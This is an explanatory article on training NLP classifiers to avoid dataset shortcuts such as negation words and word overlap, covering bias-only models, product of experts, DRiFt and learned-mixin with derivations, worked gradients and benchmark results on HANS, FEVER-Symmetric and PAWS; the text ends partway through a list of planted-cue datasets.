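# Debiasing language models against known artifacts with a deliberately biased model

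## Annotation artifacts and the idea of a bias-only model

Debiasing with a bias-only model is a way to train text classifiers on data that contains a known cue, a feature of the text that predicts the right label in the training set for reasons unrelated to the task. The literature calls such cues annotation artifacts, dataset biases or shortcuts; "bias" here does not mean social prejudice. A classifier trained in the ordinary way learns the cue, scores well on test data from the same source, and fails on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. To prevent this, researchers first train a weak classifier, the bias-only model, on the cue alone. They then use its predictions to steer the main model, the classifier they want to use, towards what the cue does not explain.

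### How crowd workers left cues in the data

Most of the early work concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) gives the premise "Kids work at computers with a teacher's help" and the hypothesis "There is no teacher in the room". The label is contradiction, but the hypothesis alone gives no legitimate grounds for choosing that label.

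The two large training sets for the task are SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs, and MNLI, with about 390,000. To build them, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely not true. SNLI's premises are photo captions from Flickr, while MNLI's come from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. The instructions gave workers little reason to be inventive, and they developed habits.

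Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) documented several of these habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. For the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which leaves out most of the detail. The neutral hypothesis adds a motive, that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradictory one uses negation, with the woman "not taking money for any of her sticks". Across the dataset, generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment; purpose clauses and modifiers such as "tall" or "sad" with neutral; and "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" with contradiction. The annotation guidelines may have caused some of this, since their worked example, about two dogs in a field, used "There are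 animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence.

Some words almost determine the label by themselves. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in the SNLI hypotheses they counted were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". "Sleeping" is common in contradictions because SNLI's premises are photo captions, which describe people doing things, and the quickest way to contradict an activity is to say that the person is asleep. Length also helps predict the label, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral.

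### Guessing the label without the premise

If the hypothesis carries this much information about the label, a classifier that never receives the premise should still do well. Gururangan and colleagues tested this with fastText, a classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly and 53.9% of MNLI's. Poliak and colleagues used a neural sentence encoder and reached 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) reports 61.8% and 52.5% for a fine-tuned version of BERT, a pretrained language model. Always choosing the most frequent label would have scored 34.2% on SNLI and 35.4% on MNLI.

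BERT is the most capable of these models but has the lowest scores, so the figures from He and colleagues probably understate how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) later reported 72% for a hypothesis-only BERT on its portion of SNLI.

These numbers show that a classifier can get a large part of its score on SNLI and MNLI without doing inference, but not that everything a hypothesis-only classifier learns is spurious. Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets and beat the majority-class baseline on six. In one of the six, the hypotheses state properties of things named in the premise, and the model correctly classified experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient. An NLI system could reasonably use such knowledge about the world. The link between "Nobody" and contradiction,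 however, comes from how paid workers wrote the sentences.

Hypotheses written by language models also contain such cues. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions as the SNLI workers and trained hypothesis-only BERT classifiers on the results. The classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy, well above the figure for human-written data. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly in contradictions. In the human-written data, classifiers still find the old cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model's top features for contradiction are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

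### Word overlap

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect cues that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, the best known of which is word overlap. Workers asked to write an entailed sentence often deleted words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of premise words, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models learn to answer entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI's training data they counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. The 261 are weak evidence against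 it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, and a model can handle those with a separate rule about negation.

### What changes between training and test

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data, where the cue still helps. Out-of-distribution accuracy, in this literature, is accuracy on data built so that the cue no longer predicts the label. He and colleagues put the difference formally. They split an input x into biased features b(x), such as particular word choices, and a remainder g(x), the meaning that truly depends on the label y. They assume the two parts are independent once the label is fixed, which gives

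p(x, y) = p(g(x) | y) · p(y | b(x)) · p(b(x)).

The first factor stays the same from training to test. In their account, the last does too, since people keep using the word "not" about as often. The middle factor changes, because "not" makes contradiction likely in the training data but may not do so in sentences from ordinary users. This definition treats dataset bias as a difference between training and test in the probability of the label given the biased features. The independence assumption is optimistic, since "not" is both a cue and part of what a sentence means, which causes trouble later.

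### Four test sets that disable a cue

To measure reliance on a cue, researchers need data where it fails. Four test sets recur in the experiments.

HANS targets word overlap. McCoy and colleagues wrote templates such as "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]" and filled them from a controlled vocabulary, with 1,000 examples per template and 30,000 in all. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. Half the pairs are entailments, and the rest are labeled non-entailment, which combines neutral and contradiction. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". In the harder templates, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause from it. For instance, "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept".

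Gururangan and colleagues created a **hard subset** of an NLI test set by running their hypothesis-only classifier over the existing test pairs and keeping the ones it got wrong. An invented example from He and colleagues illustrates the kind of pair that remains. "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats" are neutral, but the negation suggests contradiction.

**FEVER-Symmetric** is a dataset for fact verification, the task of deciding whether a passage of evidence supports or refutes a claim. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that BERT reached 61.7% on the FEVER dataset from the claim alone, while always giving the majority answer scored 33.3%. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in claims labelled "refutes". To remove such cues, they took 239 original pairs of claim and evidence and wrote a second pair for each,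 with the same label but a contrary fact. For example, one original pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that agrees, and the new pair makes him American in both. Combining each claim with the other pair's evidence gives two more pairs, both labelled "refutes". The resulting dataset has 956 pairs, and each claim appears once with each label, so the words in a claim alone can't predict the label.

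**PAWS** tests paraphrase identification. To build it, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) swapped words within real sentences, used a language model to keep only fluent results, and had five people judge each pair. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same words but have different meanings. The part used most in debiasing work comes from Quora Question Pairs, a set of user questions marked as duplicates or not. In that part, 31.3% of pairs are paraphrases, compared with 80% of the roughly 1,000 pairs with identical words in the original Quora data.

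The gap between ordinary and altered data is large on all four.

| Test set | Cue it disables | Model | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on this test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Word overlap | BERT trained on MNLI | 84% | 52% |
| Hard subset of SNLI | Words in the hypothesis | DIIN, a pre-BERT neural model | 86.5% | 72.7% |
| FEVER-Symmetric | Words in the claim | BERT trained on FEVER | 86.2% | 58.3% |
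| PAWS, Quora part | Word overlap | BERT trained on Quora pairs | over 90% | 33% |

The HANS row is from *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) and averages ten training runs; the other rows are from the papers that introduced the test sets. The models in that paper answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the HANS pairs, so their 52% score reflects nearly full marks on one half of the test and almost none on the other, rather than random guessing. The 33% on PAWS has a similar explanation, since a model that always answers "paraphrase" would score 31.3%. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), which uses PAWS to test a debiasing method, reports accuracy on duplicates and non-duplicates separately, which is a safer way to read the results.

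The hard subset contains the pairs on which the cue gave the wrong answer, so the cue is reversed there, and a hypothesis with "no" in it is more likely to be something other than a contradiction. A model that had learned to treat "no" as evidence against contradiction could improve on this subset without reasoning any better. FEVER-Symmetric is built to avoid this problem.

Most larger models no longer struggle with HANS. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 82% without task-specific training. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested seven small models that return probabilities over fixed answers instead of text. The two with fewer than a billion parameters got only 16% to 21% of the non-entailed clause examples right, while none of the models with 3 billion parameters or more showed this collapse. HANS is therefore most informative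 for models of about BERT's size, which most of the debiasing experiments use.

### Why not delete the cue

Removing artifacts by deleting the words that carry them can make labels wrong. Deleting "no" from "There is no teacher in the room", for example, reverses the sentence's meaning. Word overlap cannot be removed this way without destroying the premise. He et al. conclude that the bias lies in the features' relation to the label, not in the features themselves. Karimi Mahabadi et al. similarly object that removing hypothesis cues from a model's internal representation of a sentence also removes some information the task needs.

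Another option is to keep the words and remove the easy examples. Gururangan et al. point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word predict the remaining labels, which is a new artifact. They also note that easy examples teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. He et al. tested this option by dropping every SNLI training pair that their hypothesis-only model classified correctly and training BERT on the rest. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.8% to 71.2%.

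Better training data works when it is affordable. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to BERT's training set and raised the model's accuracy on PAWS from 33% to 85% without reducing its performance on the Quora data. However, Schuster and colleagues judged that writing a symmetric training set for FEVER by hand would be too expensive. Another option is to keep the flawed data and change how the model learns from it.

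### The recipe

The methods in this literature share a common procedure.

1. Train a bias-only model on the known bias and nothing else. For NLI this can be a classifier that receives only the hypothesis, and for FEVER one that receives only the claim. For word overlap it can be a small network fed with hand-made features, such as the share of words that the two sentences have in common.
2. Train the main model on the full input, and let the bias-only model's predictions alter that training. If the bias-only model already gives the correct label a high probability, the example counts for less. If it is wrong or undecided, the example keeps most or all of its weight.
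3. Discard the bias-only model. At test time the main model works alone.

The methods differ mainly in the second step. Product of experts, for instance, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training. The timing of the bias-only model's training also varies. He et al. finish training it first and freeze it. Karimi Mahabadi et al. train both models at once, but stop the bias-only model's loss from updating any parameters the two share.

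The procedure treats success on partial input as a sign of bias, which is only roughly true. A model that compares the words of two sentences while ignoring their order will get some pairs right for good reasons, and the main model then learns less from those pairs than it should. The procedure also needs training examples where the cue fails to predict the label. If a cue predicted the label on every example, a perfect bias-only model would leave the main model nothing to learn, and He and colleagues conclude that more data is needed in that case.

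The largest assumption is that someone has already identified the bias. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues acknowledge that without access to the data on which the model will fail, one has to know in advance which shortcuts to guard against. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) relaxes this assumption by replacing the hand-designed bias-only model with a small, weak language model, on the expectation that it will find the shortcuts unaided.

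*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for these cues. A language model proposes surface patterns as short executable tests, and the method keeps those that correlate with a label on two separate portions of the data. It then edits each pattern out of real examples to see whether a trained classifier changes its prediction. On MNLI, it recovered both the negation and overlap biases without a human naming either. Of the ten patterns tested, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, a more heavily pretrained relative, on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the cues for contradiction that BERT used, so a cue's correlation with a label in the training data does not by itself establish that a given main model needs correcting for it.

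## Product of experts: training on what a bias-only model leaves unexplained

Product of experts uses a bias-only model to guide the training of a main model. For each example, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products to sum to one, and computes the loss on the result. That loss updates only the main model. The name comes from Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002), which combines several simple models of the same data by multiplying their distributions and renormalizing.

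Three groups applied the idea to dataset bias at about the same time. DRiFt, short for "Debias by Residual Fitting", is the version from He and colleagues. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, call theirs the bias product, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues keep Hinton's name, product of experts. The mathematics below follows DRiFt, and the other two versions use the same objective.

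### What the method assumes about the test data

He et al. define dataset bias as a change between training and test data in the probability of a label given the biased features, p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)), where p is the training distribution and q is the test distribution.

They call this change "label shift", but the term usually means something else. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), it means that the labels become more or less common while the inputs that go with each label stay the same. During an epidemic, for instance, more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia causes the same symptoms as before.

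NLI artifacts behave differently. Suppose "not" occurs in 10% of hypotheses in both the training and test data, and the three labels are equally common in both. If 80% of the hypotheses with "not" are contradictions in the training data but only a third are in the test data, then "not" occurs in 24% of the training contradictions and 10% of the test ones. The sentences that go with each label have therefore changed. Lipton and colleagues correct a classifier by estimating the new label frequencies from unlabeled test data, which would not help here because those frequencies are the same.

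Researchers rarely know b(x) exactly, so DRiFt replaces it with a reduced input I(x), such as the hypothesis without its premise. I(x) is an approximation and can miss some of the bias.

### Adding the scores before the softmax

DRiFt trains the bias-only model on I(x) first and then freezes it. Each of the two models produces one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Write u(k) for the bias-only model's score for label k, and v(k) for the main model's. Ordinary training applies the softmax to v alone. DRiFt applies it to the sum of the two:

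C(k) = exp(u(k) + v(k)) / Σⱼ exp(u(j) + v(j)).

Because exponentials turn sums into products, C is also the normalized product of the probabilities that the two models give separately, B(k) for the bias-only model and M(k) for the main model:

C(k) = B(k) · M(k) / Σⱼ B(j) · M(j).

Training adjusts v to maximize log C(y), where y is the correct label. The main model has to learn what the bias-only scores fail to predict, much like a residual in statistics. At test time, u is not used.

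Clark and colleagues justify the product with much the same independence assumption that He and colleagues make in their definition of bias.

To see how the product behaves, suppose the hypothesis contains "no", so the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90. The main model, partway through training, gives it 0.60.

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model, B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
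| Main model, M | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product before rescaling | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Combined prediction, C | 0.964 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The three products sum to 0.56, and dividing by that sum gives the last row. The combined prediction is more confident than either model's because the two agree. The bias-only model favors contradiction over entailment by 18 to 1 and the main model by 3 to 1, so together they favor it by 54 to 1.

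If contradiction is the correct label, the loss, −log C(y), is 0.036. In ordinary training it would be 0.51, based on the main model's probability of 0.60. If entailment is the correct label, the loss is 4.0 instead of 1.6.

### The extra term in the objective

Taking the logarithm of the product separates the objective into three parts:

log C(y) = log B(y) + log M(y) − log Σₖ B(k) · M(k).

The first part is a constant, since the bias-only model no longer changes. The second is the ordinary maximum-likelihood objective. DRiFt therefore differs from ordinary training only by the third part, which He and colleagues treat as a regularizer, an added term that discourages certain solutions:

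R(x) = −log Σₖ B(k) · M(k).

The sum inside the logarithm measures how much the two predictions overlap, and R grows as the overlap shrinks. In the example, the overlap is 0.56 and R is 0.58. If the main model spread its probability evenly over the three labels, R would be 1.10. If it gave contradiction 0.10 and split the rest between the other two labels, R would be 2.00.

The correct label does not appear in R, so R pushes the main model away from the bias-only model's answer on every example, even when that answer is right. The log M(y) term pulls the main model toward the correct label, and what the model learns depends on the balance between the two terms.

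### The gradient and its limits

The gradient shows how strongly an example pushes each of the main model's scores up or down. In terms of the scores, the objective is

log C(y) = u(y) + v(y) − log Σⱼ exp(u(j) + v(j)).

To differentiate this with respect to v(k), take the terms in turn. The bias-only score u(y) is fixed and contributes nothing. The term v(y) contributes 1 if k is the correct label and 0 if it is not; call this number t(k), for target. The logarithm of the sum contributes exp(u(k) + v(k)) divided by the sum, which is C(k) again. The result is

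gradient on v(k) = t(k) − C(k).

In ordinary training the push is t(k) − M(k), so the method's only change is to replace the main model's prediction with the combined one. For the running example, this gives the following pushes on the three scores.

| Correct label | Training | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Ordinary | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Contradiction | Product of experts | +0.036 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
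| Entailment | Ordinary | −0.60 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Entailment | Product of experts | −0.964 | +0.98 | −0.018 |

When the cue points to the correct label, every push shrinks to about a tenth of its former size. When the cue points to contradiction but the correct label is entailment, the upward push on the entailment score rises from 0.80 to 0.98, the downward push on contradiction rises from 0.60 to 0.964, and the push on neutral nearly disappears. The product thus concentrates the correction on the label the cue wrongly suggested. A larger weight on the example could not do this, because it would multiply all three pushes by the same factor.

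He and colleagues derive the same gradient from the extra term. Differentiating R with respect to the main model's parameters gives

∇R = −Σₖ C(k) · ∇log M(k),

and the full gradient is ∇log M(y) + ∇R. They use this form to work out two limits, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also derive.

- If the bias-only model is certain and right, B(y) approaches 1 and so does C(y). The sum reduces to ∇log M(y), which cancels the ordinary gradient exactly. The example teaches the main model nothing.
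- If the bias-only model has no information and gives every label 1/3, the overlap of the two predictions is 1/3 whatever the main model does. R is then constant, C equals M, and the main model receives the ordinary gradient.

The first limit requires the bias-only model to be nearly certain of the correct label, although Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe it as the case in which that model "correctly classifies the sample". In the running example, the bias-only model gives the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.90, and a gradient of 0.036 remains. If it had given contradiction 0.40 and the other labels 0.30 each, it would still have picked the correct label, but C would be 0.667 and the gradient 0.33, close to the ordinary 0.40. The method therefore depends on the bias-only model's probabilities as well as its answers.

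A bias-only model can also be confidently wrong. *Learning from others' mistakes* examines this case in a simplified setting with two labels, where the bias-only model outputs one score, u, and the main model outputs another, v. When the positive label is correct, the gradient on v is 1 − σ(u + v), where σ is the logistic function, the two-label form of the softmax. In ordinary training, which leaves out u, a main model with v = 5 gives the correct label probability 0.993, and the gradient is only 0.007. If the bias-only model has u = −5, the two scores cancel and the gradient is 0.5. The main model keeps learning from an example it already gets right because its score has to outweigh the bias-only model's mistake.

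These examples matter most to the method, so the paper checked that MNLI contains them. Its bias-only model was TinyBERT, a pretrained language model with 4 million parameters that receives both sentences but is too small to make much use of them. Among the 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was most confidently wrong, it predicted contradiction for 46% and entailment for 51%. Nearly all of the first group had a negation in the hypothesis, and in most of the second the two sentences shared five or more words. The largest gradients therefore come mostly from pairs where the two best-known cues, negation and word overlap, suggest the wrong label. However, a mislabeled pair can also produce a large gradient, in which case the main model trains hardest on an annotation error.

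### How the cue cancels out over many examples

To explain why the main model stops using a cue, we need to look at the gradient over many examples, not just one. Suppose that 100 training hypotheses contain "no", of which 90 are contradictions, 5 are entailments and 5 are neutral, that the bias-only model has learned these proportions exactly, and that nothing else about the pairs helps to predict the label.

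Suppose the main model initially gives contradiction a probability of 0.60 on all 100 examples. In ordinary training, the 90 contradictions each push its contradiction score up by 0.40 and the other 10 each push it down by 0.60. The total is +30, so the model moves towards following the cue, and it stops changing only when it gives contradiction 0.90. With product of experts, the 90 each push the score up by 0.036 and the 10 each push it down by 0.964. The total is about −6.4, so the score falls even though contradiction is the correct label for 90 of the 100 examples.

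It stops falling when the main model gives each label 1/3. The combined prediction then equals the bias-only model's. The 90 examples push up by 0.10 each and the 10 push down by 0.90 each, which adds up to zero, so the word "no" stops moving the main model in either direction. Any remaining gradient comes from what distinguishes the 90 pairs from the 10, which in a real dataset is the relation between premise and hypothesis.

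This balance depends on the bias-only model's probabilities matching the true proportions. It also means the main model makes no use of the cue, even if the cue would still be somewhat useful on the test data.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, later gave a theoretical reason to train in this way. They start from the goal of high accuracy averaged over groups, where a group is a combination of a label and a value of the cue. With three NLI labels and a cue that is either present or absent, there are six groups, and a contradiction without negation counts as much as a contradiction with it, however rare it is in the data. They prove that the best classifier for this goal picks the label with the largest value of

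P(y | a, x) / P(y, a),

where a is the cue's value in the example and P(y, a) is how common the group is in the training data. To obtain such a classifier, they add log P(y, a) to the model's scores during training and leave it out at test time.

DRiFt does nearly the same thing. For a given example, P(y, a) is P(y | a) times P(a), and P(a) is the same for every label, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves log P(y | a), the score a perfect bias-only model would contribute. The proof assumes that each example has a single, identifiable cue value. This assumption suits a negation word better than a neural network that takes the whole hypothesis as input and picks up many cues at once.

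The same analysis describes the correction as a margin by which the correct label's score must exceed another label's. In the running example, where entailment is correct, the main model's entailment score must exceed its contradiction score by log 18, about 2.9, just for the combined prediction to give the two labels equal probability.

### Planting the label in the hypothesis

With natural artifacts, nobody knows exactly which examples are biased or by how much. He and colleagues therefore planted a bias of known strength in SNLI. They began every hypothesis with a label and the word "and", as in "contradiction and". In the training and development data, the planted label was the true one with a set probability, called the cheating rate, and a random one otherwise. In the test data it was always random. A model that relied on the planted label would therefore score well on the development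 data and poorly on the test data.

He and colleagues trained three main models at each cheating rate, both in the ordinary way and with DRiFt. One was BERT. The other two, the Decomposable Attention model (DA) and ESIM, were older networks that weren't pretrained on large text collections. DA compares the words of the two sentences without regard to their order, while ESIM reads them in order. The bias-only model was a BERT classifier that received the whole hypothesis, not just the planted word. They chose it to imitate the usual situation, in which researchers suspect that the hypothesis contains a bias but can't say what it is.

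With ordinary training, accuracy changed little under a mild bias but began to fall sharply above a cheating rate of 0.6. At 0.9, it was about 20 points lower than without the planted labels. BERT lost slightly less accuracy than the other two models. With DRiFt, accuracy fell by at most about 5 points.

Ordinary training may collapse only at high cheating rates because the planted word is a worse guide than the sentences at lower ones. A random label is correct a third of the time, so at a cheating rate of 0.6 the planted word is right for about 73% of the training examples. BERT gets 90.8% on ordinary SNLI without the word, and the word adds little to that. At 0.9 the word is right for about 93%, which makes it a better guide than the sentences.

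*Learning from others' mistakes* repeated the experiment on 20,000 MNLI training pairs, using a digit in place of the planted word and TinyBERT as the bias-only model. TinyBERT learned to use the digit without being told about it. At cheating rates of 0.6 and above, the main model lost accuracy more slowly when trained with product of experts than when trained normally. TinyBERT's accuracy fell to 0% at a rate of 0.9. Following a random digit would give about 33%, so the digits in the evaluation data presumably always corresponded to a wrong label, and the drops here are not directly comparable with those on SNLI.

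On SNLI, DRiFt's accuracy still declines at high cheating rates, and when there is no planted bias, it is slightly lower than with ordinary training. He et al. explain both results by working out the best that the method could do.

### The best case: deleting the biased examples

Suppose the bias-only model identifies the planted bias perfectly, so that it gives the correct label probability 1 on every example that leaks its label and gives each of the three labels probability 1/3 on every other example. By the two limits of the gradient, the leaking examples contribute nothing, and the others contribute exactly what they would in ordinary training. DRiFt is then equivalent to deleting the leaking examples and training on the rest.

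He and colleagues could run that deletion because they had planted the bias themselves. It gave higher accuracy than ordinary training at every level of bias, but accuracy still fell at high cheating rates. At a rate of 0.9, only about 55,000 of SNLI's 549,000 training pairs remain, so the decline comes from a shortage of clean data and would occur even if the model had learned nothing from the cue. DRiFt with the hypothesis-only model was less accurate than deletion. The hypothesis contains useful information besides the planted word, and training does little to make the main model learn what the bias-only model already supplies, which also explains why DRiFt's accuracy starts lower.

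The perfect bias-only model in this argument is an idealization. A classifier that sees only the planted word can't distinguish a leaked label from a random one, so at a cheating rate of 0.9 its best prediction always gives the planted label a probability of about 0.93. In practice, the method keeps all the examples, with small gradients for those that follow the cue and large ones for those that break it.

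Deleting examples is a poor substitute when researchers have to rely on a real bias-only model to choose them. BERT performed much worse on SNLI when the hypothesis-only classifier chose the pairs to drop. The table adds He and colleagues' results for DRiFt, the two older networks and MNLI, all on ordinary evaluation data.

| Dataset | Main model | Ordinary training | DRiFt | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
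| SNLI | BERT | 90.8% | 89.8% | 71.2% |
| SNLI | DA | 85.3% | 83.9% | 67.0% |
| SNLI | ESIM | 88.0% | 86.3% | 70.3% |
| MNLI | BERT | 84.5% | 84.3% | 65.5% |
| MNLI | DA | 72.2% | 68.6% | 57.5% |
| MNLI | ESIM | 78.1% | 75.0% | 63.0% |

DRiFt lowers BERT's score by a point or less and the older networks' scores by 1.4 to 3.6 points. Deletion lowers scores by 14 to 20 points. He et al. attribute the losses to having less effective training data and to DRiFt not being designed to do well on the training distribution.

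Deletion may also do so much worse because it creates the new artifact that Gururangan and colleagues warned about. Of the 100 hypotheses with "no", deletion would keep only the 10 that are not contradictions. Product of experts also keeps the other 90, whose small gradients add up to just enough to offset those from the 10.

The smaller gradients slow training. With DRiFt, He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes over the data instead of the usual four, and the other two networks for 80 instead of 30.

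### The worst case: a cue without exceptions

At a cheating rate of 1, the planted word correctly predicts the label of every training example, and models trained with either ordinary training or DRiFt guess at random on the test set. Ordinary training fails because nothing pushes the main model to use the meaning of the sentences instead of a word that is always right. DRiFt fails because the main model's gradient is zero throughout. No choice of loss function can fix this, since the training data contain nothing that separates the cue from the task. Liu and colleagues state the same limit for their own method. He and colleagues suggest adding altered examples as well as collecting more data.

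Performance declines before that point. In the 20,000-pair experiment on MNLI, a cheating rate of 0.9 leaves about 2,000 pairs whose labels contradict the cue, and 0.99 would leave 200. *Learning from others' mistakes* describes this as a "few-shot regime", in which the main model must learn the task from a few exceptions.

The number of exceptions needed depends on the data and on what else researchers do with it. Liu and colleagues used image datasets where only 0.5% of the training samples went against the cue. Their method beat the best previous results by 6.0 points on Colored MNIST, where the color of a handwritten digit usually predicts its value, and by 4.6 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10. They also mixed existing samples to create more exceptions, so the gain did not come from the corrected loss alone.

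A bias-only model that is too capable can cause a similar failure on data with plenty of exceptions. When *Learning from others' mistakes* replaced TinyBERT with a model ten times as large, the main model's accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%, below chance. The larger model had learned much of the real task, so the product steered the main model away from the task as well as the bias.

### A later comparison on natural cues

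Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, retested product of experts on BERT as one of several methods to compare with their own. They averaged results over five training runs per method. On out-of-distribution tests, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.7% for MNLI, from 55.9% to 61.9% for FEVER, and from 33.8% to 51.3% for Quora question pairs. On ordinary data from the same sources, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for MNLI, 1.9 for FEVER and 1.1 for Quora question pairs.

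These gains still leave many errors, and they did not extend to every kind of difficult example. Korakakis and colleagues also ran stress tests, which for MNLI include pairs padded with irrelevant phrases such as "true is true". Averaged over the three tasks, BERT scored 63.1% on these tests after both ordinary training and training with product of experts.

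## Learned-mixin: tests with planted label tokens

Learned-mixin is a product of experts in which the main model sets the weight of the bias-only model's prediction for each example. Clark and colleagues introduced it because the plain product assumes that the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label, which is often untrue of real data. They tested both methods on copies of MNLI with artificial cues, one of which was designed to violate this assumption.

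### Why multiply the two predictions

Write b for the cue in an example, r for everything else in the input x, and y for a label. The sign ∝ means that two sides are equal once the values for all labels are rescaled to sum to one. The derivation has five lines:

(1) p(y | x) = p(y | b, r)

(2) ∝ p(y | r) · p(b | y, r)

(3) = p(y | r) · p(b | y)

(4) = p(y | r) · p(y | b) · p(b) / p(y)

(5) ∝ p(y | r) · p(y | b) / p(y)

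Line 1 splits the input into its two parts. Line 2 applies Bayes' rule with r held fixed, leaving out the division by p(b | r) because that number is the same for every label and disappears in the rescaling. Line 3 uses the assumption that, given the label, the cue is independent of the rest of the input. Line 4 applies Bayes' rule to p(b | y), and line 5 drops p(b), which is also the same for every label.

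The bias-only model estimates p(y | b). We can't estimate p(y | r) directly, because nobody knows how to remove the cue from the input. Training therefore fits the product of the bias-only model and the main model to the labels. If the bias-only model supplies p(y | b), the main model does best by supplying the remaining factor, p(y | r), which is the prediction we want at test time. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) writes the same relation as log p(y | r) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | b) + constant.

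### The class prior

Line 5 divides by p(y), the share of training examples with each label, but Clark and colleagues leave this division out of the product they train. Suppose 80% of a task's examples are labeled "yes" and 20% "no", and that in one example neither the cue nor the rest of the input is informative. Each part alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.80. Multiplying the two parts' probabilities gives 0.64 for "yes" and 0.04 for "no", which normalizes to 94% for "yes" because the product counts the prior twice. Dividing by p(y) brings the answer back to 80%.

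Training fits the combined prediction to the data, so the main model's predictions would shift to offset the double counting. In this example, they would move to 50% for each label, and the 80% would come from the bias-only model. At test time, without the bias-only model, the main model would predict as if the two labels were equally common.

Clark and colleagues give a different reason for each type of task to justify ignoring the prior. MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so p(y) hardly matters. In their question-answering tasks, the models pick a position in a passage, and the bias-only model cannot easily learn a prior over positions. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, they wanted to remove the prior from the main model anyway. None of these reasons applies to a classification task where some labels are more common than others and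 their frequencies stay the same at test time. A follow-up by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, added the prior as a separate term so that it would enter each prediction only once.

### What independence rules out

Suppose "not" signals contradiction in MNLI's fiction pairs but not in its telephone speech. A hypothesis-only model may be unable to tell the genres apart, so it gives "not" the same average weight in both. The main model can recognize the genre from the premise, so it can predict when the hypothesis-only model will be wrong. Line 3 no longer holds, because the rest of the input now carries information about how the cue relates to the label.

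Independence also fails when both parts of the input carry the same information, because the product then counts that information twice, as it does the prior. The 2020 follow-up trains a small model and a large one together, under the constraint that the final layer of each must predict the label as well as it can alone. Information in both models then makes their combined prediction overconfident, which raises the loss, so training tends to remove it from one of them. The constraint raised accuracy from 69.4% to 74.3% on images of handwritten digits when a colored patch that had usually given away the answer was made random. It made almost no difference on HANS (64.3% and 64.4%) and lowered accuracy by about a point on animal photographs with misleading backgrounds.

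### Three planted cues

Each of the artificial datasets adds a digit to the start of every hypothesis: "0" for entailment, "1" for contradiction or "2" for neutral.

- **Indicator:** the digit matches the correct label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder:** the digit matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one of the three labels without choosing between the other two.
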